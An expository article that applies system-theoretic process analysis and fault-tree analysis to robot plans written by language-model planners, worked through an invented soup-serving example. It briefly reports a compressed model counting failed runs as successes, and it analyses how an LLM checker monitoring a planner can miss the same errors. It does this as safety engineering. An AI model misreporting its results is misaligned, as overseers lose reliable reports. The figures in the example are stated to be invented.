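# Hazard identification for robot plans generated by language models

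## How language models plan for robots, and what a hazard analysis looks for

Hazard identification is the part of safety engineering that searches for ways a system could cause harm, ideally before the system goes into service. Engineers have long practised it on chemical plants, aircraft and factory machines. They now also apply it to robots that act on plans from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A person asks for a drink or a tidy kitchen, the LLM writes a sequence of actions, and the robot performs them. Two established methods can be used on these plans. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for problems in the commands and feedback between controllers and the things they control. Fault-tree analysis starts from one unwanted event, such as a burn, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

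### From instruction to motion

The LLM in such a robot, called the LLM planner, receives an instruction and a description of the scene, usually a text that lists the objects, the places and the actions available to the robot. It outputs the plan, a text that lists high-level actions in order. Separate software, the low-level controller, turns each action into motion by computing a path for the arm or the wheels. Sensors then measure what happened. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes the whole process as a loop, because every action changes the scene that the robot observes next. The survey adds that completing a task depends on the physical effects of the actions, however plausible their sequence looked.

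In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) built the full chain in simulation, with a wheeled robot arm in a two-room household. The LLM calls on a small set of tools. Look-Around returns the robot's location and a list of nearby objects, Move-To finds a route and follows it, Grab picks up an object, and Place puts it down. Each tool returns a line of text reporting success or the reason for failure. If Place fails because a shelf is full, the LLM can write a new plan. No other program keeps a record of the world, so the information about which shelf is full exists only in the text the LLM has accumulated.

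That picture can be wrong even when each action reports its own result. The harder of the two tasks was to swap a mug and a cube, which requires putting one of them somewhere temporary. A heavily compressed copy of DeepSeek V3.1, a 2025 model, left the objects in the right places in 75.5% of 306 runs but counted every run as a success.

Vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA, take camera images and an instruction and output the robot's motion directly, without a written plan. A hazard analysis that goes through a plan step by step therefore has no steps to examine in these models. Shaji and colleagues place them at the level of the skills that a planner calls on.

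### A plan for warming soup

The following example is an invented illustration and comes from no experiment. A household robot receives the instruction "warm the soup and take it to my grandmother in the bedroom". The scene description lists a pot of soup, a stove, an empty bowl, a kitchen, a bedroom and one person in the bedroom. The LLM planner returns eight actions:

1. `PLACE(pot, stove)`
2. `SWITCH_ON(stove)`
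3. `WAIT(300 s)`
4. `SWITCH_OFF(stove)`
5. `POUR(pot, bowl)`
6. `PICK(bowl)`
7. `GOTO(bedroom)`
8. `HAND_OVER(bowl, person)`

Each name stands for a whole skill. PLACE includes fetching the pot, and POUR includes lifting it, tipping it and setting it down again. WAIT counts seconds. HAND_OVER holds out the bowl and releases it when the gripper senses a pull. The scene description doesn't include the soup's temperature or amount, or whether the grandmother is awake and able to hold a full bowl.

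A flat list is the simplest form a plan can take. Three others are common, and the last step of the soup plan looks different in each:

| Form | The hand-over in that form | What a program can check before the robot moves |
|---|---|---|
| Action list | `HAND_OVER(bowl, person)` | The robot has such an action, and the objects exist |
| PDDL | Precondition: the robot holds the bowl and is in the same room as the person. Effect: the person has the bowl | Every precondition holds when its step comes, and the last state meets the goal |
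| Behaviour tree | If the condition "person is awake" succeeds, hand over; otherwise put the bowl on the table | The tree is well formed and contains only known actions |
| Program code | `if awake(person): hand_over(bowl, person)` followed by `else: place(bowl, table)` | The code is valid and calls only functions that exist |

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a formal language in which each action has preconditions and effects, so a program can step through a plan and find the first action that cannot run. In LLM+P, the language model only translates the request into PDDL, and a conventional search program finds the plan. *PDDLCoder* (2026) also uses LLMs to write PDDL for such a program. The translation is a weak point. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, cite a test of GPT-4o, a 2024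 model, in which 96.1% of its PDDL was readable by a program and 94.4% was solvable, but only 24.8% matched the meaning of the original text. A planner that works from a wrong description can produce a formally correct plan for the wrong task.

Behaviour trees are popular because they can react while the robot is moving. *BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) explains that a periodic signal runs from the root of the tree to its leaves, which are actions and conditions, and each node it reaches returns success, failure or "running". A fallback node can try another branch when one fails. Program code can also react, through loops and conditions. The flat list runs the same way whether or not the grandmother is asleep, but a behaviour tree or a program could hold the soup back until she wakes, if the LLM wrote such a branch and the robot has a sensor that can detect whether she is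 awake.

The checks in the last column of the table test whether a plan can run. Before execution, Izzo and colleagues' validator rejects any tree with faulty syntax or an action the robot lacks. It would still accept a tree that has the robot hand someone a bowl of boiling soup, because it doesn't check for hazards.

### Loss, hazard and harm

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as any outcome that stakeholders will not accept, which can include death, injury, damaged property, a failed mission or a leak of private information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the gas over empty land that day. Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses because engineers can control the release but not the wind. For the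 soup robot, one loss is a burn to a person, and a matching hazard is that the robot brings scalding liquid within spilling distance of someone.

Machinery engineers use the word "hazard" differently. ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), is the basic machine safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", where harm is physical injury or damage to health. The hot stove is a hazard by this definition, and so is the soup while it stays hot. Neither is a hazard in STPA, because Leveson and Thomas reserve the word for states that the system should never enter, and the robot needs a hot stove and hot soup to do its task. They give the example of an aircraft in flight, which could lead to a loss but which nobody wants to prevent. The nearest ISO term to an STPA hazard is "hazardous situation", a circumstance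 that exposes a person to a hazard.

STPA can also cover more kinds of damage than ISO 12100, which leaves out damage to property, domestic animals and the environment. A scorched worktop can therefore be a loss in STPA but falls outside the standard. The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps both definitions, although a note adds that the same process can be used for property and animals. The revision was still a draft in July 2026, when the German standards body's listing, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), gave 14 September as the end of public comment. STPA's definition of a hazard is more practical for plans because it identifies a state that one step can cause and a different step could avoid.

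### Estimating risk, checking rules and refusing requests

Under ISO's draft, designers first define the limits of the machine, then identify its hazards, estimate the risk of each, decide whether that risk needs reducing, and reduce it if so. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. An estimate for the soup robot would need to include how often five minutes of heating leaves soup scalding and how often a bowl spills at the hand-over. Hazard identification involves working out whether and how these events can happen, which can be done without numbers. This helps with LLM planners, few of which have been in service long enough to have an accident record. The draft also warns against assuming that risk is low because there is no accident history.

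Checking a plan against rules is another separate task. Temporal logic, a formal language for order and time, can express a rule such as "the stove is never on while no one is in the kitchen". If the rule's author counts the robot as someone, the soup plan passes, because the robot stays by the stove until it has switched it off. But the check would miss the hazard of scalding soup, because the rule covers only unattended stoves.

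Each task in DESPITE, a collection of test tasks by Zhang and colleagues, comes with a list of danger conditions, for example that putting a knife on a table is dangerous when a child is near the table. A program counts how many of these conditions a plan triggers. The result is exact and repeatable, but it covers only the listed dangers. An LLM drafted the list from sources such as household-task collections, a database of social norms and hospital injury records. Human reviewers then rejected 32.6% of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks. The program therefore depends on hazards that were identified during drafting and review, before it checked any plan.

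Refusing malicious requests takes less analysis of the plan, since the trouble is usually visible in the wording. A robot should refuse to pour the soup over the grandmother, and a filter that reads only the instruction may be enough to block the request. ISO's draft excludes illegal misuse from risk assessment. Zhang and colleagues use the term semantic-level safety for refusing malicious requests and motion-level safety for matters such as collision avoidance. Between the two they place the safety of the plan, meaning the actions the planner chooses. "Warm the soup and take it to my grandmother" contains nothing that a filter would block. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point that an instruction without harmful wording can still lead to hazardous physical actions, because text filters do not check the action against the physical world.

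### Harm without a fault

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." One plan moves the robot to the table and puts the knife on it. Another opens a drawer, puts the knife inside and closes the drawer. The robot can perform every action in both plans, and both achieve the goal, but only the first leaves the knife where the child can get it.

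In the soup plan, the problem is time and temperature. If the pot holds a single portion, five minutes on a strong hotplate will bring it to the boil. WAIT correctly counts 300 seconds, the stove heats as it should, POUR spills nothing, and the gripper lets go when it senses a pull. The grandmother pulls, finds the bowl too hot to hold, and drops it in her lap. An inspector who tested the eight skills one at a time would have passed them all. The decisive error is in step 3, but the injury doesn't happen until step 8. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) regard this kind of delay as typical of long robot tasks, in which the robot can look competent at each step while hidden risk builds up.

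Safety engineers know this pattern from older software. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that software usually does exactly what its developers intended, but that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. Software rarely fails the way a valve does. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was meant to shut down the descent engines as soon as leg sensors detected the ground. Unfolding the legs produced a false signal, as engineers could have expected, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface.

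An LLM planner is a more extreme case than Leveson's examples. The lander's software had written requirements, so a reviewer could in principle have found the gap in them. Nobody wrote requirements for the soup plan, because developers specify the skills and the LLM combines them anew for each instruction. The plan also doesn't fit easily under the malfunctions in ISO's draft, which include "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI, because the soup robot's behaviour didn't evolve and the robot carried out its intended function. The draft also requires designers to look for hazards that arise when a robot is working as intended.

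### Kinds of evidence

Whether hazard analysis works on such plans is partly a theoretical question. The definitions and logic of STPA and fault trees determine which causes each method can find and what it must assume about the controller and its model of the world, but not how often those causes occur. Case studies of real robots and aircraft show whether engineers can complete the analysis and what it finds, but they seldom have an independent list of hazards for counting the ones it missed.

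Some experiments give many LLM planners the same tasks and measure how often they write dangerous plans. On the harder DESPITE tasks, even the most capable planner wrote a dangerous plan more than a quarter of the time. Other experiments run an automatic hazard analysis before the planner and can show whether it stops unsafe commands and how many harmless ones it blocks. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, in which an LLM examines each command for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards at the levels of the task, the environment and the user. This gives twelve combinations to examine before any plan is written.

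That arrangement makes a language model the safety analyst, so tests of LLMs in this role must check whether their analyses are complete and correct. The tool can also go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an LLM-based analysis tool and reports hazards including unlogged model calls and safety reports emailed with validation errors unresolved.

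## System-theoretic process analysis applied to a generated plan

### The theory of accidents behind STPA

STPA is based on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), Leveson's theory of how accidents happen. In STAMP, a system is safe as long as its behaviour stays within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Losses occur when people, machines and surroundings interact in a way that breaks a constraint. A broken valve can cause this, and so can a working valve that closes at the wrong moment. Engineers using older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures that starts with a broken part and ends in a loss, so they make parts more reliable or put barriers between one failure and the next. STAMP includes such chains as one kind of cause among several.

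A working protection system contributed to an explosion in 2014 at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and gave off gas. The protection system then closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it, as its designers intended, but this also trapped the gas. The operators added heat because the reactor seemed slow to start, and no instrument showed them how fast the temperature was rising. Leveson found that the protective devices all worked as designed. Everyone involved had believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once confirmed this, but the composition of the catalyst later changed and nobody repeated the tests.

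Leveson explains such accidents with a control loop. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. The controller's process model is its set of beliefs about that process, and its control algorithm turns those beliefs into control actions. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) lists what a process model contains: the current state of the system, the ways that state can change, and the required relationships among the system's variables. For the soup, these would include that the stove is on, that soup on a hot stove gets hotter, and that soup must be cool enough to hold before anyone receives it. Whether an LLM has a process model in this sense is a separate question.

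*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) adds four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, the ability to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of the system. The soup robot has a goal and can act on the stove and the bowl, but it has no way to find out how hot the soup is. It therefore does not meet the third condition, whatever plan the LLM writes.

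Claims that STPA outperforms older methods need some caution. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every evaluation STPA had found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. In 2026 Leveson wrote that there have been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the process industry's method of looking for deviations from intended conditions. She added that the published ones often use simple systems and inexperienced STPA teams. Inexperienced teams would make STPA look worse than it is, but using them also leaves the size of any advantage unknown.

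### Purpose: losses, hazards and constraints

The handbook divides STPA into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. The purpose consists mainly of a list of losses, which the stakeholders choose, and a list of hazards that could lead to them. For the soup robot the losses might be:

- L-1: A person is injured.
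- L-2: The home is damaged.
- L-3: The grandmother goes without her meal.

Four hazards lead to these losses:

- H-1: The robot brings scalding liquid within spilling distance of a person [L-1].
- H-2: A heat source runs with no food on it, or with neither a person nor the robot beside it [L-1, L-2].
- H-3: The robot lets go of a full vessel that nothing else supports [L-1, L-2].
- H-4: The robot ends the task without delivering the meal [L-3].

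The labels in brackets let a reader trace any later result back to a loss. H-4 is included because without it, the best robot would be one that never served soup. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, and describing them without naming individual parts or using the word "unsafe". "The robot serves soup unsafely" would give the analyst nothing to check, and "the gripper fails" would name a single cause and draw attention away from the others.

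The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint on the whole system. H-1 becomes "liquid that the robot brings near a person must not be scalding". A constraint can also cover the case where the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if scalding liquid is near a person, the robot must detect this and move the liquid away. The analyst leaves specific solutions, such as a thermometer or a cooling time, out of both constraints because choosing one this early could cause the analyst to overlook a better one.

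The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas draw the boundary around the parts that designers have some control over. The soup robot's designers can change its skills, the scene description and the standing instructions to the LLM. They probably can't retrain the LLM, and they can't control whether the grandmother stays awake.

### The control structure

A control structure is a diagram that places each controller above what it controls, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback. In the soup robot's control structure, the user is at the top and sends an instruction to the LLM planner. The planner sends the plan to the low-level controller, which sends movements to the arm, wheels and gripper. The stove, the pot and the bowl are at the bottom.

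Less information travels upwards. Joint sensors and a force sensor in the gripper send readings to the low-level controller, which reports the success or failure of each action to the planner. The user gets a message at the end. The planner receives the scene description only once, before it writes the plan. By the time the first success report arrives, the planner has written all eight steps, so the report doesn't change the plan unless the system asks for a new one.

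The grandmother is also a controller. The gripper lets go when she pulls on the bowl, so she and the low-level controller both command it. Leveson and Thomas warn that two controllers of the same process may each make assumptions about what the other is doing. The grandmother may reasonably assume that a robot offering her a bowl has checked that she can hold it. No part of the robot has checked this, and the diagram shows no feedback to the planner about what she says or how awake she is.

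The STPA Handbook describes a way to find feedback missing from the control structure. The analyst lists each controller's responsibilities, then works out what information the controller needs to meet them and what feedback could supply it. If the planner is responsible for serving soup at a safe temperature, it needs the soup's temperature, which only a measurement can supply, and the soup robot doesn't take one. If the planner is responsible for handing the bowl only to someone who is ready, it needs information about whether that person is awake, which the scene description leaves out.

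An arrow in the diagram shows only that a command can be sent. Leveson and Thomas leave the questions of whether it will arrive and whether anyone will obey it to the loss scenarios.

### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. The analyst checks whether each command could lead to a hazard in any of four cases: the controller doesn't give it; the controller gives it; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it lasts too long or stops too soon.

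Leveson and Thomas write every UCA in five parts, which form the columns of this table. The planner is the source each time.

| | Source | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | LLM planner | does not provide | `SWITCH_OFF(stove)` | when the stove is on and the next step takes the robot out of the kitchen | H-2 |
| UCA-2 | LLM planner | provides | `HAND_OVER(bowl, person)` | while the soup is scalding | H-1 |
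| UCA-3 | LLM planner | provides | `HAND_OVER(bowl, person)` | while the person is asleep | H-3 |
| UCA-4 | LLM planner | provides too early | `SWITCH_ON(stove)` | before PLACE has put the pot on the stove | H-2 |
| UCA-5 | LLM planner | provides for too long | `WAIT(300 s)` | while a single portion stands on a strong hotplate that is on | H-1 |

The eight-step plan avoids UCA-1 and UCA-4 because it includes a SWITCH_OFF and puts PLACE before SWITCH_ON. Another plan for the same instruction might not avoid them. If the pot holds only one portion, the eight-step plan results in UCA-5, which leads to UCA-2. UCA-3 depends on the time of day. A person who is asleep can't take a bowl but could knock it while turning over, and the gripper would sense that as a pull.

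The context in a UCA has to be the true state of the world. "The planner provides HAND_OVER when it wrongly believes the soup is lukewarm" is badly formed because a false belief is a possible cause of the UCA and belongs in the next step. "The planner provides HAND_OVER, resulting in a burn" is also badly formed because it gives a result instead of a context, and nobody could derive a rule from it. A UCA stays in the table even if a safeguard exists. A smoke alarm in the kitchen is no reason to delete UCA-1, since the alarm might fail and the designers would still want the planner to turn the stove off.

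The types can overlap, as in UCA-5. In the handbook, duration applies only to commands that last, such as continuous braking. When separate commands start and stop something, the analyst considers their timing instead. WAIT lasts, but the heating begins with SWITCH_ON and ends with SWITCH_OFF, so the same problem could appear in the table as "provides SWITCH_OFF too late". It could also count as an excessive parameter, because the planner chose the value of 300 seconds. The choice matters little as long as the long heating is recorded somewhere.

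Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but the list has grown. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, records that early versions of STPA lacked "applied too long". It was added in 2011, after a more systematic search found hazardous commands that analysts had missed. The claim of completeness also covers only the types, not the contexts, so an analyst who never thinks of a sleeping person will not write UCA-3.

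The analyst again inverts each UCA to get a constraint on the controller. Thomas's introduction gives a sentence pattern for each type of UCA, such as "Controller X shall provide command Y when D" for a missing command. UCA-3 becomes "the LLM planner must not provide HAND_OVER while the person is asleep". A program could check such a constraint if someone translated it into temporal logic and the program had data on whether the person was asleep.

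### Loss scenarios

Loss scenarios explain why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe one might not take effect. In the handbook, the analyst starts from a UCA and works backwards around the control loop, looking for anything that could account for it. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that this "feels ad-hoc" next to the strict form of the UCAs, and offers a formal procedure instead. It sorts the scenarios for each UCA into four classes, according to where in the loop the trouble begins. For UCA-2 they are:

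| Class | General form | Scalding soup at the hand-over |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller | The input correctly shows the context, but the controller gives the command anyway | The planner's input shows that the soup is scalding, but the plan still contains HAND_OVER |
| 2. Feedback | The context is true, but the input doesn't adequately show it | The soup is scalding, but nothing in the planner's input shows it |
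| 3. Control path | The controller doesn't give the command, but the process receives it | A revised plan leaves out HAND_OVER, but the low-level controller runs an older copy |
| 4. Controlled process | The process doesn't receive the command, but behaves as if it had | The robot is only carrying the bowl past when the person pulls at it and the gripper lets go |

For a missing command, classes 3 and 4 cover cases where the planner gives the command but the hazard still occurs. For example, the planner issues SWITCH_OFF but the robot's finger slips off the knob (class 3), or the stove switches off but the hotplate stays hot and keeps heating the pot (class 4). Inspecting the plan alone would not reveal either failure.

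The analyst goes through the classes twice. In the first pass, the analyst writes broad scenarios like those in the table and looks for broad solutions, which may remove a scenario before anyone has studied its details. In the second, the analyst looks for specific causes and remedies. Thomas asks the analyst to consider causes both with and without a failed part.

#### A false process model

Suppose the planner writes the soup plan again and leaves out step 4, SWITCH_OFF. This omission is UCA-1. The scene description correctly lists a stove with a manual switch, and the plan includes a step to turn the stove on. This is a class 1 scenario because the planner has the information it needs.

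Thomas then asks why the controller would make such a decision. The analyst examines its responsibilities, its control algorithm, its process model, how it updates that model, its internal state or mode, and any other inputs that might conflict. One possible cause is a false process model, since the planner's output fits an induction hob that switches off when someone lifts the pot. Thomas considers such an explanation incomplete until the analyst can say where the error came from. It may be a default that preceded the scene description and that the words "manual switch" did not override. With an LLM, this remains a guess until someone tests it, for example by adding "the stove stays on until switched off" to the description and counting how often the plan then includes the missing step.

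The safety constraint is that the LLM planner must provide `SWITCH_OFF(stove)` after every `SWITCH_ON(stove)` and before any GOTO that takes the robot out of the kitchen. The planner could break this rule for reasons nobody has found, so the designers could also have the low-level controller block any move out of the kitchen while the stove is on.

#### Missing feedback

UCA-2, handing over scalding soup, can occur even if the planner uses all its inputs well. It falls in class 2 because no input shows that the soup is scalding.

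Thomas finds causes that involve no failure by assuming that every sensor works and asking what would make it give the misleading signal. The Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors responded to vibration, so an analyst would ask what could make the legs vibrate while the lander was still in the air. The soup robot's closest substitute for a temperature signal is the report that WAIT has succeeded, which means that 300 seconds have passed. The analyst would therefore ask when a 300-second wait could leave the soup scalding. Any cook would know that this can happen when the portion is small, the hotplate is strong or the soup is already warm.

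Another cause is specific to plans written in advance. The planner commands the hand-over before heating begins, so a thermometer read only during planning would measure cold soup. The safety constraint must therefore also specify when the temperature is measured. The robot must not execute `HAND_OVER(bowl, person)` unless a reading taken after `POUR` shows that the soup is below a set temperature. If the plan is a flat action list, the low-level controller would have to enforce this constraint by withholding the action. Alternatively, the planner could write a behaviour tree that includes a temperature check.

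Leveson and Thomas describe a related flaw, in which a control algorithm relies on earlier commands having worked. Their example is an automatic brake that withholds a command because an earlier one should already have slowed the aircraft. Every step after the first in a flat list has this weakness. If POUR misses the bowl, the robot still sets off for the bedroom unless a failure report stops it.

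#### How well the procedure works

Thomas lists trials of the procedure from 2016 to 2024 on nuclear, space, aviation, automotive and software systems, and reports that each trial uncovered critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. In one trial, these included catastrophic flaws in an aircraft control system that had already passed certification. He also notes that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

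These results come from the developer and don't include a count of what the procedure missed. People who re-examine a complex system often find something new, whatever method they use. The four classes are useful regardless of the trial results because a reviewer can see at once if an analyst has left one empty.

### Counting the work

Eight actions and four types of UCA give 32 questions. Each answer depends on the context. Suppose six yes-or-no variables describe it: whether the soup is scalding, the stove is on, the pot is on the stove, the robot is in the kitchen, the person is awake, and the person can hold a full bowl. They combine into 2⁶ = 64 contexts, so the full table has

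8 × 4 × 2⁶ = 2,048 cells.

At one minute per cell, an analyst would need about 34 hours to analyze a plan that the LLM wrote in seconds, and a seventh variable would double that time.

Analysts don't fill in all these cells. Seven of the eight actions are single commands with no duration of their own, so the duration question doesn't apply to them. That leaves 25 questions and 1,600 cells.

Merging contexts saves far more. Thomas's thesis sets out every combination of variables in a context table, and then marks the variables that don't matter to a given answer. The example is a controller for train doors. Four two-valued variables make 16 contexts, but the table needs only six rows, because if the train is moving, keeping the doors shut is safe whatever the other three values are. The question of whether the planner may provide HAND_OVER shrinks in the same way:

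| Soup scalding? | Person awake? | Able to hold a full bowl? | Contexts covered | Hazardous to hand over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | 32 | Yes, H-1 |
| No | No | Doesn't matter | 16 | Yes, H-3 |
| No | Yes | No | 8 | Yes, H-3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 8 | No |

Four rows replace 64, and the stove, the pot and the kitchen disappear from the question.

Thomas also keeps the values coarse. The speed of a train is continuous, but a door controller needs only "moving" and "stopped". Similarly, "emergency" can stand for fire, smoke and toxic gas, as long as all three require the same response from the doors. Together, the values must cover every possibility. Thomas chooses the variables by identifying the conditions involved in each hazard. H-1 involves scalding liquid and a nearby person, so the table includes temperature and distance but not the colour of the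 bowl.

The tables can also reveal conflicts. For one command and a context c, let HP(c) mean that providing the command leads to a hazard, HNP(c) that not providing it does, and R(c) that the rules require the controller to provide it. Safe rules must satisfy two conditions:

- HP(c) ⇒ not R(c)
- HNP(c) ⇒ R(c)

If HP(c) and HNP(c) are both true, no rule can satisfy both conditions. This happens in the third row of the soup table, where the grandmother is awake and the soup is cool enough, but she can't hold a full bowl. Handing it over leads to H-3, and withholding it leads to H-4 because waiting won't make her stronger. A program can detect such a conflict but usually can't resolve it. Thomas recommends changing the design so that neither hazard occurs. Here the designers could add an action that puts the bowl on a bed table within her reach.

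Even with pruning, the method depends on the analyst to identify the relevant variables, as Thomas acknowledges. If nobody thinks of a child running along the corridor, none of the 2,048 cells will include the child, and the reduced table will still look complete.

### The step, the order or the whole plan

The analysis so far has treated each step as a control action. Strictly, though, the planner sends the low-level controller one message, the plan, which contains all the steps. STPA allows either a step or the whole plan to be the control action. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with broad actions, such as an aircraft's climb, and later refining them into commands for pitch and thrust. Thomas's thesis treats a whole passing manoeuvre as one control action to avoid a separate table for every button the pilots press.

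Treating the whole plan as the control action gives four questions and 256 cells. These questions differ from those about single steps. An analyst would ask whether the planner should provide any plan while the grandmother is asleep or ask the user first. The analyst would also ask what happens if the plan comes too late, after she has eaten, or if it was right when the LLM wrote it but someone has since moved the pot. However, the analyst would not ask about the 300 seconds at this level.

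The order of steps is harder to treat as a unit. Eight steps have 40,320 possible orders, and most of the differences don't affect safety. But there are only 28 pairs of steps, and few of them matter: SWITCH_ON must follow PLACE, SWITCH_OFF must come before the robot leaves, and some form of cooling must come between heating and HAND_OVER. The analysis doesn't need a separate unit for these, because Leveson and Thomas allow a UCA's context to include previous actions, and "out of order" is already one of the types.

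Analysing steps also makes the results reusable across generated plans. An analysis of an aircraft's brakes stays useful for as long as the design lasts, but an analysis of one soup plan is out of date when the next instruction arrives. The robot's skills change much more slowly. "HAND_OVER while the soup is scalding" also applies to tea and any other hot drink the robot hands to someone. With the same six variables, a robot with 20 skills would need 5,120 cells before pruning, but the analyst would fill them in once instead of once per plan. The analyst would then need to ask only the broader questions about whole plans, for each kind of task.

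This division works poorly for WAIT, which is harmless unless something is heating, cooling or leaking. Analysing WAIT separately would not reveal the danger of scalding soup. The designers could instead merge steps 2 to 4 into a single skill that heats food to a given temperature and then switches the stove off. The planner would no longer choose the waiting time and could not omit SWITCH_OFF, but the robot would need a thermometer, which it currently lacks.

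## Fault trees and failure-mode tables applied to the same plan

STPA finds commands that could lead to harm, but it doesn't show how many things must go wrong together, or how often they will. Fault-tree analysis, which works back from a single unwanted event, can show both. Engineers at Bell Labs introduced the method in the 1960s for a ballistic missile, according to Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey, *Fault Tree Analysis*. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that an early risk calculation for Apollo gave an unacceptably low chance of success, which discouraged NASA from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

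### Gates, basic events and minimal cut sets

The unwanted event, called the top event, goes at the top of the tree. The analyst writes its immediate causes below it and joins them with a gate. An AND gate means the event above occurs only if all the events below it occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The analyst repeats this for each cause until reaching basic events, such as a stuck switch, that need no further breakdown.

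Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to trace causes back one step at a time. Someone who jumped from "person scalded" to "the planner forgot to let the soup cool" would overlook a stove that stays on. Under their "no miracles" rule, analysts can't count on a lucky breakdown to prevent an accident. The soup robot's gripper opens when someone pulls on the bowl, so the analyst can't assume that it will jam shut just when the soup is too hot.

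A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. A minimal cut set with a single member is a warning because that one fault is enough to cause the accident. Combinations of faults are easy to overlook. In an example from *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024), Microsoft Copilot drew a fault tree for a system that needs two of its three parts to work, but left out one of the three pairs of failures that would stop it.

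If events A and B are independent, their probabilities combine as follows:

- AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR gate: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

When the probabilities of the minimal cut sets are small, analysts can estimate the probability of the top event by adding them.

### A fault tree for the scalding

The eight-step soup plan has no safeguards against hot soup, so suppose the designers add two. Standing instructions now tell the LLM planner to include a cooling step, a ten-minute `WAIT` between `SWITCH_OFF` and `POUR`. A second LLM, the checker, reads each plan and should reject any that lacks this step. The tree for the new design looks like this:

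```
Person scalded at the hand-over  [AND]
├─ The soup is scalding when the robot offers it  [OR]
│  ├─ The robot runs a plan with no cooling step  [AND]
│  │  ├─ P: the planner omits the cooling step
│  │  └─ C: the checker passes the plan
│  └─ H: the stove switch sticks and the hotplate stays on
└─ The soup reaches the person's skin  [OR]
   ├─ D: the person spills the bowl
   └─ G: the gripper opens although nobody pulled
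```

The top event is ((P and C) or H) and (D or G), which expands into four minimal cut sets. The probabilities below are invented: 2% for P, 5% for C, 1 in 10,000 for H, 10% for D when the bowl is scalding, and 1 in 1,000 for G.

| Minimal cut set | Planning error | Hardware fault | Probability per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, C, D | Yes | None | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001 |
| P, C, G | Yes | Gripper | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000001 |
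| H, D | No | Stove | 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 |
| H, G | No | Stove and gripper | 0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001 |

The sum is about 0.00011, or one scalding in 9,000 meals. The set {P, C, D} accounts for 90% of it and contains no broken part. A better checker would therefore reduce the risk much more than a better stove switch.

### Common-cause failure

In the fault tree, multiplying 2% by 5% gives an estimate that 0.1% of plans reach the robot without a cooling step. This is correct only if the checker misses 5% of the omissions that the planner actually makes. A checker built on a similar model may fail on the same requests as the planner. If it misses half of the planner's omissions, the figure is 2% × 50% = 1%, ten times as high, and the robot scalds someone about once in 1,000 meals.

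Safety engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three redundant components that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion demands. If just 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a manufacturing flaw that inspectors missed, they fail together once in 100,000 demands, or 10,000 times as often.

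The usual way to put this into a tree is the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of failures whose cause also defeats the other components. For the checker to miss half of the omissions when it would otherwise miss 5%, β must satisfy

β + (1 − β) × 0.05 = 0.5,

so β is about 0.47. The analyst adds the shared cause to the tree as a new basic event X, "the request misleads both models". This creates the cut set {X, D}, in which one event gets past both the planner and the checker.

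Two models can fail together even if they have nothing in common except that both find the same requests difficult. Suppose, again with invented figures, that most requests mention heating ("warm the soup") and a few don't ("bring Grandma her soup"). Testers measure the checker on plans from which they have removed the cooling step:

| Request | Share of requests | Planner omits cooling | Checker misses an omission | Both |
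|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions heating | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Doesn't mention heating | 10% | 11% | 41% | 4.51% |
| All requests | 100% | 2% | 5% | 0.46% |

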